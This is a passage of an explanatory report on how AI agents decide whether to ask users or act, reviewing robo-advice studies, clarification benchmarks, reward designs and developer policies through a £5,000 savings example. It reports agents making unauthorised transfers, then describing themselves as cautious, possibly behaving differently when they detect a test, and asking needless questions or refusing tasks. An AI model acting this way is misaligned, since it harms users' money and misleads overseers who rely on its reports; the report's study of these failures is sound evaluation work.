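A high score can be reasonable. GPT-5.4's use of tax-advantaged accounts depended mainly on whether the client had an education goal, which is sensible because one of those accounts was a college savings plan. There is also no agreed formula for weighting risk tolerance. The study shows that the models relied heavily on one answer, not that each portfolio was wrong. It also doesn't test the £5,000 case directly, because the shortest time horizon in the profiles was one to five years, which excludes a client who needs her money in six months.

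If the investment horizon is missing, a model may assume a long one. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, told three models from 2024 to imagine being an individual investor and gave each the same questionnaire 100 times. Only one of the 300 completed questionnaires gave an investment period of less than three years, and six gave three to five years. This is only indirect evidence, because the models were describing an imaginary investor, not guessing about a real client. But an agent that made the same assumption about the user would treat her deposit as long-term savings.

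### The same client on two different days

Heavy reliance on one answer about risk matters more because many people's answers change. Bakshi and colleagues took 800 households from the American survey that had asked the same people about risk in 2007 and 2009. They asked seven recent models what percentage of each household's savings should be in shares, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, keeping the rest of the profile the same.

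The proportion recommended for shares changed by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Among households whose answer had changed, it changed by 24 to 35 points. On £5,000, that is £1,200 to £1,750 moving into or out of shares because she ticked a different box. Repeating an identical request changed the advice by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so randomness in the models explains little of the difference. Rewording the request, or telling the model to act in the client's best interest, didn't reduce the difference much.

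The effect was largest for younger people. Advice moved by 20 points on average for households under 40, and by 10 points for those aged 60 or over. Younger people changed their answers more often. The models also reacted more strongly to these changes, since they limited older clients' shares whatever the answers.

Some change in the advice is reasonable, since advice should change if a client's attitude does. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as the reliability of the answer justified. That estimate depends on several assumptions, including how much of the change between 2007 and 2009 was real. If the answers were much more reliable than those to any single question they know of, the excess would be small for six of the models and might disappear for the seventh, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

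They then tried to make the advice steadier. One method was to warn the model that about four in ten people change their answer. Another was to add a clarifying question. For this test they took 200 households and changed today's answer by one level from the previous one. In one version, the client said when asked that she had picked the wrong statement. In another, she said that she had changed her mind on purpose. These are the averages across the seven models:

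| What the model received | Movement caused by a mistaken answer | Response to a real change, compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| The new answer only | 33.5 points | 100% |
| The new answer and a warning | 17.8 points | 52% |
| A clarifying question and the client's reply | 1.9 points | 112% |

The warning made the models discount every change, including those that clients meant. In the main test, it also raised the recommended share allocation from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no financial risk. For the £5,000, that would put £1,100 into shares against the user's stated wishes. The clarifying question removed nearly all the unwanted movement and kept the response to real changes, because the answer let the model distinguish between the two.

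This was a best case for asking, because the researchers wrote both the question and the replies, and each reply was clear. A real client may not remember why she answered differently, and an agent would have to notice the change and decide to ask. Such a question also doesn't replace asking when the client will need her savings. The household profiles didn't include that information, and the models had to answer with a single percentage, so they couldn't ask for it.

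Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help either. When researchers also gave the models clients' answers to three questions about how likely they were to make particular investments, the advice became more cautious and differed less between clients. For six of the seven models, the advice did not become detectably more consistent relative to the differences between clients.

### Whether suitability questions are only a formality

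These results support an old complaint about suitability questionnaires, that a firm can ask every required question and still know little about the client. In 2011 the FCA's predecessor examined eleven tools for measuring clients' attitudes to risk and found that nine had weaknesses that could lead to flawed results. Clients also have reasons to click through quickly, and a firm that wants to sell shares can word its questions to make clients seem more willing to take risks. Human advisers don't always use the answers well. Bakshi and colleagues cite research in which advisers often gave similar portfolios to clients with different profiles.

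Behaviour is also an unreliable guide to risk tolerance, as the experiments with gambles showed, and the client's eight months of inactivity don't reveal whether she is saving for a flat. An agent that studied her behaviour instead of giving her a questionnaire would have far more data, and she couldn't tick the wrong box by accident. But its measurement would still be weak, and she would no longer be able to see what the advice was based on.

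Even a poor questionnaire creates a record. If a client says in January that she needs the money in March and the firm recommends shares, an ombudsman can compare her answer with the advice. If a model instead inferred a ten-year horizon from her bank statements, she may never learn of the assumption, let alone that it was wrong. The firm could record its inferences too, but the record would protect her only if she had a chance to correct it before the trade.

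The rules also forbid a firm to advise when it lacks necessary information, however confident its software is. Under Article 54(8) or its British equivalent, an agent that wrongly put the chance of a client needing the money early at 1% would still have to ask. The drawback is that some people who would have done well in shares stay in savings because they never finish the questionnaire. Targeted support reduces this problem by requiring less information, and it leaves the purchase to the customer.

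But the duty to stop works only if someone notices that information is missing, and a careless answer on a completed form looks the same as a considered one. Bakshi and colleagues therefore suggest that a suitability assessment should report how much the recommendation would change if the client answered again. They present this as an idea to test and don't claim that current law requires it. A robo-adviser running this check on the £5,000 might find that the neighbouring answer would move a third of the money, which would be a good reason to ask her again before buying anything.

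## Testing whether agents ask at the right moment

If a robo-adviser asks a client when she will need her £5,000, one case isn't enough to tell whether it noticed that the date was missing or asks every client, even those who have already given the date. Several recent benchmarks therefore include two versions of each task that differ in a single detail, so that the agent should act in one and ask in the other. For example, a user asks for a replacement pair of trainers. Her past orders are all size 6 in the first version and split evenly between sizes 6 and 7 in the second. The agent passes only if it orders the trainers in the first version and asks about the size in the second.

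Scoring the two versions together matters because a very simple agent can do perfectly on one of them:

| Agent | Tasks where it should ask | Tasks where it should act | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always acts | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Is right nine times in ten | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The last two rows are based on the assumption that an agent's errors in the two versions are unrelated. If a test contained only unclear requests, the agent that always asks would score highest, though nobody would want to use it.

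### Gaps that don't matter

Li and colleagues used matched pairs to test the rule described earlier, that an agent asks only if no single action would be acceptable for everything the user might want. The tasks are dividing objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments, and matching people across two groups by preference. In some pairs a preference is missing, in others the group hasn't settled its goal, and in the rest the limits may be impossible to meet. Software solves every problem exactly, so the right decision doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

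OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.57% of 4,320 tasks, but it got both tasks right in only 85.56% of pairs, and all six right in 65% of the groups of three related pairs. Half the tasks called for action, and 303 of its 321 errors came in those. It held back needlessly in 14% of the tasks that called for action and made the wrong decision in under 1% of the others. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern, with 468 of its 551 errors in tasks where it should have acted.

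Astra's pair score is almost exactly the 85.28% expected if its two kinds of error were unrelated. The split between the two is therefore more informative than the pair score. An agent with Astra's pattern would tend to ask the user about her plans for the £5,000 even if her answer couldn't change the choice because an instant-access account paid more than shares.

### How the answer format changed the decision

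The original instructions did not always specify how to lay out an answer. When a request was impossible, the model had to propose loosening a limit and name the action that would then become possible. Astra recognised all 720 of these cases, but none of its answers passed the full check because it left the required "action" field empty or omitted it. In some answers, it put the action in a different field.

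Li and colleagues then gave three models 2,160 of the tasks under three sets of instructions. One was the original, one listed the exact fields to fill in, and one also asked for evidence, such as the best action under each preference the user might have. These are the shares of pairs in which both decisions were right:

| Instructions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
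| Original | 85.7% | 74.1% | 84.4% |
| Exact fields | 89.2% | 81.7% | 91.6% |
| Exact fields and evidence | 95.2% | 88.7% | 94.0% |

The share of Astra's answers that passed every check rose much further, from 51% to 97%, but much of that gain came from supplying the missing fields. The table counts only the decisions, which also changed, probably because a model can't fill in "best apartment if rent matters more" and "best apartment if the commute matters more" without working out both. If the two are the same apartment, the model can identify that it doesn't need to ask, whereas a model that skips this step can detect only that a preference is missing.

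On a separate set of pairs, which shared more of their surface features, listing the fields raised Astra's score from 76.7% to 98.3%. Having the models choose from four complete answers instead of writing their own improved Astra's and Gemini's decisions but lowered Claude's accuracy from 90.6% to 83.4%. A developer who wants fewer needless questions might therefore start by having the agent write down what it would do under each possible answer, then test whether this helps their model.

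### When the doubt is about permission

A solver can't determine whether a user has given permission, so a test of permission needs people to decide what the agent should do. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. A model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Most scenarios belong to one of 48 matched pairs, which vary whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo it, and whether other people will see the result. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the proposed action is either to move a thumbnail to the bin, where the user could restore it for 30 days, or to delete it permanently.

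Three computer science students labelled every scenario. They were unanimous on 79, split two to one on 70, and reached no majority on the remaining seven. On the simpler question of whether to act, their agreement was 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pochampally treats their labels as a reference point, not as the truth.

Ten models then judged each scenario five times. They matched the students' majority between 51% and 73% of the time, while always asking for permission would have matched it 48% of the time. The models differed mainly in how often they chose to act when the students wouldn't have. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55% of those cases, compared with 20% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In the 27 purchasing scenarios, the rate at which models chose to act ranged from 13% to 77%.

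A high agreement score was weak evidence of good judgement. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a rule that only looks for 29 words and phrases, such as ones that suggest risk. It agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%). The models' decisions moved in the expected direction in 46% to 71% of pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students most often, yet raising the stakes never changed how often it acted.

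When the user had not requested the action, each model's rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, while the students' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%. People in Yan's experiment were similarly relaxed about extra actions such as buying a lounge pass. The students' view seems reasonable for a calendar change that the user can reverse, but the models' stricter approach fits the law of agency better for a payment. Whether other people would see the result hardly affected the models' behavior, which is a concern in cases like the folic acid in the shared shopping basket.

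A review found that 13 of the 24 pairs meant to change only the stakes or reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. When Pochampally excluded those pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's reaction to higher stakes shrank from 42 points to 12, while Claude Opus 4.8's grew from 65 to 100.

Three of the models also took a test in which a written policy settled each case. They scored between 97.3% and 100%, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, and all six of their errors were unnecessary questions. They also made no mistakes at 17 decision points from simulated shop customer service. The models can follow a clear rule about when to ask, at least in short cases, but do much worse when they have to interpret a vague instruction. This gives users a good reason to set limits such as "up to £20 an order".

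### Judging an action and taking it

In most of the results so far, the model answered a question about what to do. Pochampally also turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out with simulated tools, one of which let them ask the user. Every model asked less often than it had when judging the same scenarios:

| Model | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
|---|---|---|
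| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

The comparison can't show why, because when the models acted, they had to think of the action themselves, and the instructions also no longer mentioned permission. But it does show that a developer can't ask the underlying model what it would do and use the answer to estimate how often an agent will check with its user.

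Asking helps only if the agent can use the answer. Whenever a model asked a question, Pochampally replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action." The model acted after 97.5% of simple requests for permission but after only a third of questions about timing, since "yes" doesn't answer a question like "now or tomorrow?"

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 matched pairs of tool-use tasks. The agent should finish the job in one version of each pair and refuse or ask in the other, for example because a detail is missing, two records conflict or a tool has failed. In 97 pairs, the agent can discover the problem only partway through the task. Software checks whether the agent took the critical action, and a language model judges its final message.

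The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 got almost the same pair score as Gemini, 59.4%, but was right 79% of the time when it should have stopped, compared with 65% for Gemini. The models were no more likely to stop when a task would change something, for example by sending money, than when it only called for a report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since, so these percentages are probably out of date.

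Liu and colleagues describe 115 runs in which the agent took the critical action and then wrote as if it had held back. Other agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Three models tried to send $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. A tester who read only the final messages might have marked some of these runs as cautious, so a payment test has to check whether the agent asked before it paid.

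### Inventing the missing details

An agent that doesn't ask for a missing detail may make it up. For the benchmark Noisy-ToolBench, Wang, Shi and colleagues (*Learning to Ask*, 2024) had ten volunteers write 1,000 instructions for online services. Of the faulty ones, 56% left out something essential, such as the time for an alarm. The researchers then wrote 200 faulty instructions and found that models often filled the gaps with invented values. GPT-4o asked the right question in 52% of cases with missing information and 12% of cases where the instruction contained an error. The reasoning model o3-mini never asked about either, though it made the correct request to the service in 16% of the cases with missing information.

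A prompt telling the models to check for missing or wrong details raised GPT-4o's figures to 90% and 60%. But every instruction in the main test was faulty, so an agent that always asked could have earned a perfect score for its questions. Wang and colleagues partly dealt with this by counting redundant questions. They also tried the prompt on 200 clear instructions, where it did no harm.

An agent also has to know when to stop asking. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests this by extending 1,020 ambiguous requests into conversations with six kinds of simulated user. Depending on the kind, the user answers precisely, answers vaguely, changes the subject, contradicts themselves, states something false or refuses to answer. At each turn the model should either ask again or answer the request.

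Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early, especially as a conversation goes on. A small Qwen model made the right choice 87% of the time on the first turn and 21% on the third. But their results also include many cases where models asked again when they should have answered. Because of this error, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right only 37% of the time after a precise reply, and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 14.5% of the time after a refusal.

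### Too many questions or too few

At first sight these results conflict, since Astra asked too much and most of the other models asked too little. Differences between the tests explain much of this:

| Test | What the model works with | More common error |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A complete puzzle and a list of possible decisions | Holding back needlessly |
| Pochampally, judging | A described action and four listed responses | Going too far, for most models |
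| Liu and colleagues | A task to finish with tools | Acting when it should stop |
| Luo and colleagues | A conversation with a difficult user | Answering too early, but with many exceptions |
| Wang and colleagues | A faulty instruction and tools | Inventing details |

In the puzzles, asking is easier than acting, because the model can ask without proving anything, but to act correctly it has to prove that one apartment is best under every possible preference. This would explain why asking the model for evidence reduced the errors. When the model uses tools, acting is easier, because each step leads to the next and nothing forces it to stop. The models may also treat a missing preference differently from missing permission.

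Results also depend on the model, though the same model can look cautious in one test and bold in another. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that use a computer on behalf of simulated people. In information-finding tasks, where users left the most unsaid, Astra asked a clarifying question in only 23% of cases, yet this was the highest rate of any model tested. All but one of the others asked in 5% of cases or fewer.

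An agent can also ask too many questions and still miss the important one. Of the 609 questions in *PersonaCUABench*, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with the user's requirements. *iPrefBench* (2026) distinguishes between facts an agent could infer from a user's history and facts only the user can supply. The best agent asked for just 44.3% of the latter. Adding a separate step for asking questions raised that figure and helped agents complete more tasks, but it also increased the share of unnecessary questions. Agents therefore need to choose their questions better, and a test can reward that only if it includes both kinds of fact.

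### How a test can mislead

Many tests of agents use a language model to play the user, and the model may be more helpful than real users are. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take the place of the simulated customers in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were more polite, complained less and gave more details at the start, such as a full name, email address and order number. Those extra details are a particular problem when testing whether agents ask at the right moment, because an agent doesn't need to ask for information the user has already given.

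In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the model that simulated the customer moved an agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. With real users, the agent succeeded 51% of the time for speakers of Standard American English and 39% of the time for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated customers predicted its results less accurately for the second group.

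*AppWorld-UL* (2026) is more reassuring. Its reviewers judged only 4 of 312 simulated replies to be wrong, and changing the simulator made little difference. But they judged whether a person would respond similarly, without comparing the replies with those of real users. Each reply can be plausible even if the simulated user is far more patient than most people. Simulated users can also make asking look worse than it is. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the simulated answers contradicted the task, and the agents scored about half as well in those runs as in the others.

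The wording of a test can also hint at the right answer. A list of options that includes "ask for permission" reminds the model that it can ask. Shimizu and colleagues pushed their shopping agents away from asking by telling them that the user didn't want unnecessary interruptions. When Pochampally presented the same decisions in five formats, the share of cases in which GPT-OSS-20B chose to act changed by up to 52.5 percentage points, though the largest change for Claude Opus 4.8 was 4.2. A developer that reports how often its agent confirms purchases should therefore test the agent with the same prompt it will have when serving customers.

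If a test rewards every question, agents can score well with useless ones. *CLEAT* (2026) found that methods that asked about unclear requests at similar rates could differ widely in how well they recognised which requests were unclear. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses a score that penalises irrelevant questions:

Ask-F1 = 2 × P × R/(P + R)

P is the share of the agent's questions that are relevant, and R is the share of the gaps in the task that its questions address. If a task has three gaps, an agent that asks fifty questions, three of which cover the gaps, scores 0.11, while an agent that asks two questions and covers two gaps scores 0.8. But the answer to a relevant question may not affect what the agent should do, as with the earlier question about who the £5,000 was for, so a list of gaps should include only those that could change the right action.

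Scoring software can count a formatting error as an error of judgement. In a follow-up test by Li and colleagues, the software rejected 501 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 540 first answers because the model had wrapped them in formatting marks. Pochampally found that a strict check accepted 59% of the models' tool calls, while two human reviewers judged from a sample that about 95% did what the scenario intended.

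An agent may also recognise that it is in a test, for example because the shop sells only four products. It might then ask more than it would in a real shop, or take risks it wouldn't take with real money. This makes the attempted $5 million transfers hard to interpret. Testers can check for this by comparing how often the agent asks about routine purchases in the test and in real use. A large difference would suggest that the test is unrealistic, though it wouldn't prove that the agent had recognised the test.

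### A test for a payment agent

Suppose a developer wants to test a shopping agent before release. The simulated user has given it a standing instruction: "household goods, up to £20 an order, and ask me about anything new". She also makes individual requests, such as "replace my trainers" or "buy me a kettle for under £30". The developer writes 20 pairs of cases for each of these details:

| Detail varied | The agent should buy | The agent should ask or stop |
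|---|---|---|
| Permission | She says "Buy a white shirt under £30" | She says "Find a white shirt under £30" |
| Spending limit | Her usual household order costs £18 | The same order costs £24 |
| Purchase history | Her last six pairs of trainers were size 6 | Three were size 6 and three were size 7 |
| Unstated preference | One kettle is both the cheapest and the quickest to arrive | The cheapest kettle is the slowest to arrive |
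| Checkout | The total matches the product page | The shop adds a trial membership that renews at £15 a month |

The kettle pair tests whether the agent can proceed without asking about a missing preference that doesn't matter, since in one version the choice is the same whether the user cares more about price or speed. The checkout pair tests whether the agent can stop partway through.

The agent works in a realistic copy of a shop, with the same prompt as the version customers will use and tools to search, read the user's past orders, fill the basket, pay and message the user. The software records the order of these steps, and a question sent after payment counts as a failure. The developer writes the user's replies in advance, and the agent receives one only if its question asks for the missing information. It must then finish the task correctly. The agent should attempt each case several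 times because its decisions can vary between attempts.

The user's words determine what the agent should do in the permission and spending-limit cases. For the other cases, at least ten potential users say what they would want the agent to do. A pair counts towards the main score if eight or more of them agree on both halves. The developer analyses the disputed pairs separately by comparing the agent's decisions with what each person wanted.

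The two kinds of error need different costs. Suppose a needless question costs the user £1 in time and annoyance, and a purchase that the agent should have asked about costs her £15 on average in return postage, lost money and effort. The developer should replace these figures with estimates from real users. If people agree on all 100 pairs, three imaginary agents might get these results:

| Agent | Bought when it should | Asked or stopped when it should | Both right | Cost in the test |
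|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | £100 |
| Eager | 98 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 59 of 100 | £602 |
| Careful | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 76 of 100 | £95 |

The careful agent asks 20 needless questions and makes 5 wrong purchases, which cost 20 × £1 + 5 × £15 = £95. The agent that always asks does almost as well on cost, but only because half the cases in the test call for a question. In real use, perhaps 950 of every 1,000 purchases would be routine. On that assumption, and with the same error rates, the costs per 1,000 purchases are:

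- Always asks: 950 × £1 = £950
- Eager: 19 × £1 + 20 × £15 = £319
- Careful: 190 × £1 + 2.5 × £15 = £227.50

The careful agent is still the cheapest, but the eager agent is now cheaper than the one that always asks. If fewer than about 3.3% of purchases called for a question, the eager agent would be the cheapest. The developer therefore needs to know how often real purchases call for a question, which the test can't measure.

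A low average cost also doesn't excuse buying a shirt that the user only asked the agent to find. The developer should therefore separately require that the agent never pay when the instruction rules it out. The 20 permission pairs are too few to check this, because an agent that passed all of them could still be making such purchases up to 14% of the time, at the 95% confidence level. To bring that limit below 1%, it would have to pass about 300 such cases without a failure.

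Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents with simulated users first, then checking whether the ranking holds when people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Here, the developer could have real shoppers repeat some cases of each kind. If the shoppers found the careful agent's questions confusing and gave up on their orders, that agent might lose its lead, and the developer should then rely on the shoppers' results.

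## Training and instructing agents to ask

If a developer's shopping agent, like the eager one in that test, often buys when it should ask, the developer can retrain the model, rewrite its instructions, or limit what the agent can do without the user. Retraining is the hardest, partly because the usual training method may have taught the model to guess.

### Why a guess can beat a question

After a language model has learned from large amounts of text, developers usually train it on people's judgements. Raters read a conversation and two possible replies and pick the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to write more replies like the ones they picked. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this discourages the model from asking questions. If someone asks who won the football last night, one reply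 might name a team and the other might ask which kind of football they mean. The first looks complete, while the benefit of the second appears only in the model's next reply, which the rater never sees.

Their remedy is to let the conversation continue before scoring the model's first response. For each request, they simulate several users who mean different things by it. If the model asks a question, each user answers it and the model replies again. The question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted, while a direct answer's score is the share it satisfies immediately. If four users mean four different things, a direct answer can satisfy only one of them (25%), while a question that leads to the right answer for three scores 75%. Ties go to the direct answer, so training doesn't favor questions that help nobody.

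Zhang and colleagues trained three small models this way, using real Google searches for which several people had marked the answers. They tested them on 1,960 questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. The scores below compare the answers the models gave with the answers the users wanted, and a perfect score is 100:

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
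| Always asks, after seeing examples of questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same, plus ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| The same, plus simulated outcomes instead of ratings | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, with simulated outcomes | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The ratings in the third row came from a scoring model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. These ratings made Llama 3 slightly worse, while simulated outcomes helped all three models.

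Some of the gain may have come from hints in the replies of GPT-4, which played the user and knew the expected answer. The researchers discarded any reply that contained the answer, but a reply can help rule out other answers without containing the right one. Llama 3's score on unambiguous questions rose from 31.2 to 42.9 when it always asked for clarification, even though those questions needed none.

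The last row matters most for agents, because they have to decide when to ask. The Llama 2 model that could either ask or answer gave direct answers to 44% of the questions. Its choices matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices with the same share of direct answers. It was better at recognising when its own direct answer would be right (61.9% compared with 55.4%). The method therefore taught the models to ask better questions but taught them much less about when they needed to ask.

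### Rewarding the choice to ask

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and learns from a numerical reward. They take exam questions, mostly in mathematics and medicine, and remove details that affect the answer. A question about chest pain might lose the patient's age and history of diabetes. A larger model plays the user, supplies a missing detail only if the trained model asks for it, and sets the reward:

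| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before its last turn instead of asking | −2 |
| Asks about none of the missing details | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of them | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1 |
| Answers correctly on its last turn | 1 |
| Answers wrongly on its last turn | −1 |
| Is still asking on its last turn | −2 |

They tested the result on AskBench, a benchmark they built in the same way. Training raised a small model's accuracy on questions with missing details from 33.2% to 61.5%. When it gave a final answer, it had obtained every missing detail 67.9% of the time, up from 21.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, which are generally much stronger models, did this about 12% of the time. Only 3% of the trained model's conversations included a question after it had everything it needed.

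The same training made the model ask about requests that were already clear. On a separate set of tasks, it asked questions about 94% of the vague ones, up from 65%, but it answered only 62.5% of the clear ones directly, down from 100%. All the scores for clear tasks are multiples of an eighth, so there may have been only eight such tasks, and the size of the drop is uncertain. A drop makes sense, because every request the model trained on had something missing, so it never earned a reward for answering immediately. Zhao and colleagues say that developers can tune this tendency to ask to suit how much interruption users will accept.

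The same model set the rewards and scored the tests, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce what that model scores highly. The missing details were also facts with a right answer, whereas a user who asks for "a nice coat" may not know what is missing.

### Setting the price of a question

A developer can discourage needless questions by subtracting a penalty, c, from the reward whenever the model asks a question. *PACT* (2026), a method for robots that assist people, does this. The reward for acting without asking is 1 when that is right and −1 when it is wrong. The reward for asking is 1 − c when the question is necessary and −c when it is unnecessary.

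Let p be the chance that acting without asking would be a mistake. On average, acting earns 1 − 2p and asking earns p − c, so asking pays only if:

p > (1 + c)/3

With a penalty of 0.2 per question, the robot asks only if it is less than 60% sure. With a penalty of 2, it never asks. The formula also shows why a reward that suits a household robot may not suit an agent investing someone's money. Suppose an agent is about to invest the user's £5,000 in shares, with a 0.2 chance that she will need the money early. Buying without asking earns a reward of 0.6, while asking earns at most 0.2. The agent would buy even if there were no penalty for asking, and on the earlier figures the user would end up £160 worse off on average than if it had chosen savings.

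There are two causes. The reward counts a forced sale of shares as no worse than any other mistake, although it leaves the user £1,600 worse off than savings and buying shares correctly gains her only £200. The reward also gives the agent no credit for a task it completes after a needless question. Changing these settings moves the threshold a long way:

| Credit for the task after a needless question | Penalty for a mistake | Price of a question | The agent asks if the chance of a mistake is above |
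|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.2 | 40% |
| None | 1 | 2 | It never asks |
| Full | 1 | 0.2 | 10% |
| Full | 8 | 0.2 | 2.2% |
| Full | 8 | 0 | 0%, so it asks whenever it has any doubt |

The penalty for a mistake therefore has to depend on what is at stake. If it is the same for all mistakes, the agent will ask too few questions about savings or too many about toothpaste.

*Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) tested an agent that collects preferences for later tasks on the web. When the researchers removed the penalty for asking questions, the agent asked 1.79 times as many. Its task score rose by 0.07, but its score after deductions for the questions fell by 0.257. The agent also had a separate penalty for requesting sensitive information. Without that penalty, its measured disclosure risk rose from 0.058 to 0.092, while its task score barely changed.

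A high penalty for asking can delay a question as well as prevent it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives a mathematical model of an agent that can either search for an answer or ask a busy person. In one example, the agent asks immediately if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. Searching first makes sense if the answer is in a file. But if only the user knows whether she will need the £5,000, a high penalty just makes the agent read more of her email before it asks.

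Some questions also take more effort than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) therefore increases an agent's base penalty for asking a question if the question is hard to read or if its answer is unlikely to help, so "Size 6 or 7?" would incur a smaller penalty than a paragraph about cushioning.

### What developers tell their models

Developers also publish documents describing how their models should behave. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the burden of asking. In an ordinary conversation, the model can often make a reasonable assumption and state it. If it is acting for someone whose goals are unclear, it should be cautious and avoid irreversible harm. A revision in September 2025 added that an agent should stay within a scope agreed with the user, including what it may spend and which side effects are acceptable.

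Askell and Carlsmith wrote much of the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026. It says Claude should seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Because waiting for a reply can hold up a long task, it also says Claude should look for ways to avoid the delay, such as sending a question and continuing with other work, or making choices that the user can see and reverse. The constitution advises special caution about destructive actions, because a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before one.

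Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is newer and still a draft, released for public consultation in September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page document that focuses on human control and will guide model development from 2027. The draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. THE Journal reported in the same month that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule.

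The three approaches would affect different parts of the £5,000 task. Under OpenAI's rules, the agent should notice that "put my spare £5,000 to work" sets no clear scope, and agree on one with the user before it trades. Under Anthropic's, it could compare funds and prepare an order while it waits for her answer, but should not place it. If she had set a limit of £1,000 per trade, Microsoft's rule would require the agent to stop at the limit and tell her, rather than split the purchase into five trades.

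OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidance leaves the model to judge whether a request is unclear and how bad a mistake would be. Pochampally's tests showed that models are much better at following a specific rule than at interpreting a vague instruction. A developer should therefore turn the general principles into rules such as "if the user says 'find', do not pay". The policy cards that Shimizu and colleagues tried do the same for an individual user.

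### Measuring confirmations

Developers report some of their tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model or product. OpenAI published one in January 2025 for Operator, an early agent that used a web browser. OpenAI first ran the agent without its safeguards on 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors. Five were severe or hard to reverse, such as sending an email to the wrong person or setting the wrong date for a medication reminder. OpenAI then trained the agent to ask for confirmation before risky actions. On 607 tasks covering 20 kinds of risky action, it asked at the right point 92% of the time on average.

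At that rate, the agent would miss a confirmation before about one risky action in twelve. The figure also doesn't count needless confirmations, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. In July 2025 OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent, which also asked before consequential actions and was trained to refuse some, such as bank transfers. Refusing is safer than missing a confirmation, but it means the agent can't do that task.

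Later models are more capable but not necessarily better at stopping. Liu and colleagues found in 2026 that a model's ability to hold back was largely unrelated to its ability to complete tasks. Of the 17 models they tested, 13 got both versions right in fewer than half the pairs. Developers therefore have to train and measure restraint separately from capability.

### How often a working agent stops

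Tests show what an agent does in situations that researchers have chosen. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines real use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and of other companies' agents that run on its models. In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These were the commonest reasons:

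| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
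| To get approval before acting | 11% | Their requirements had changed | 5% |

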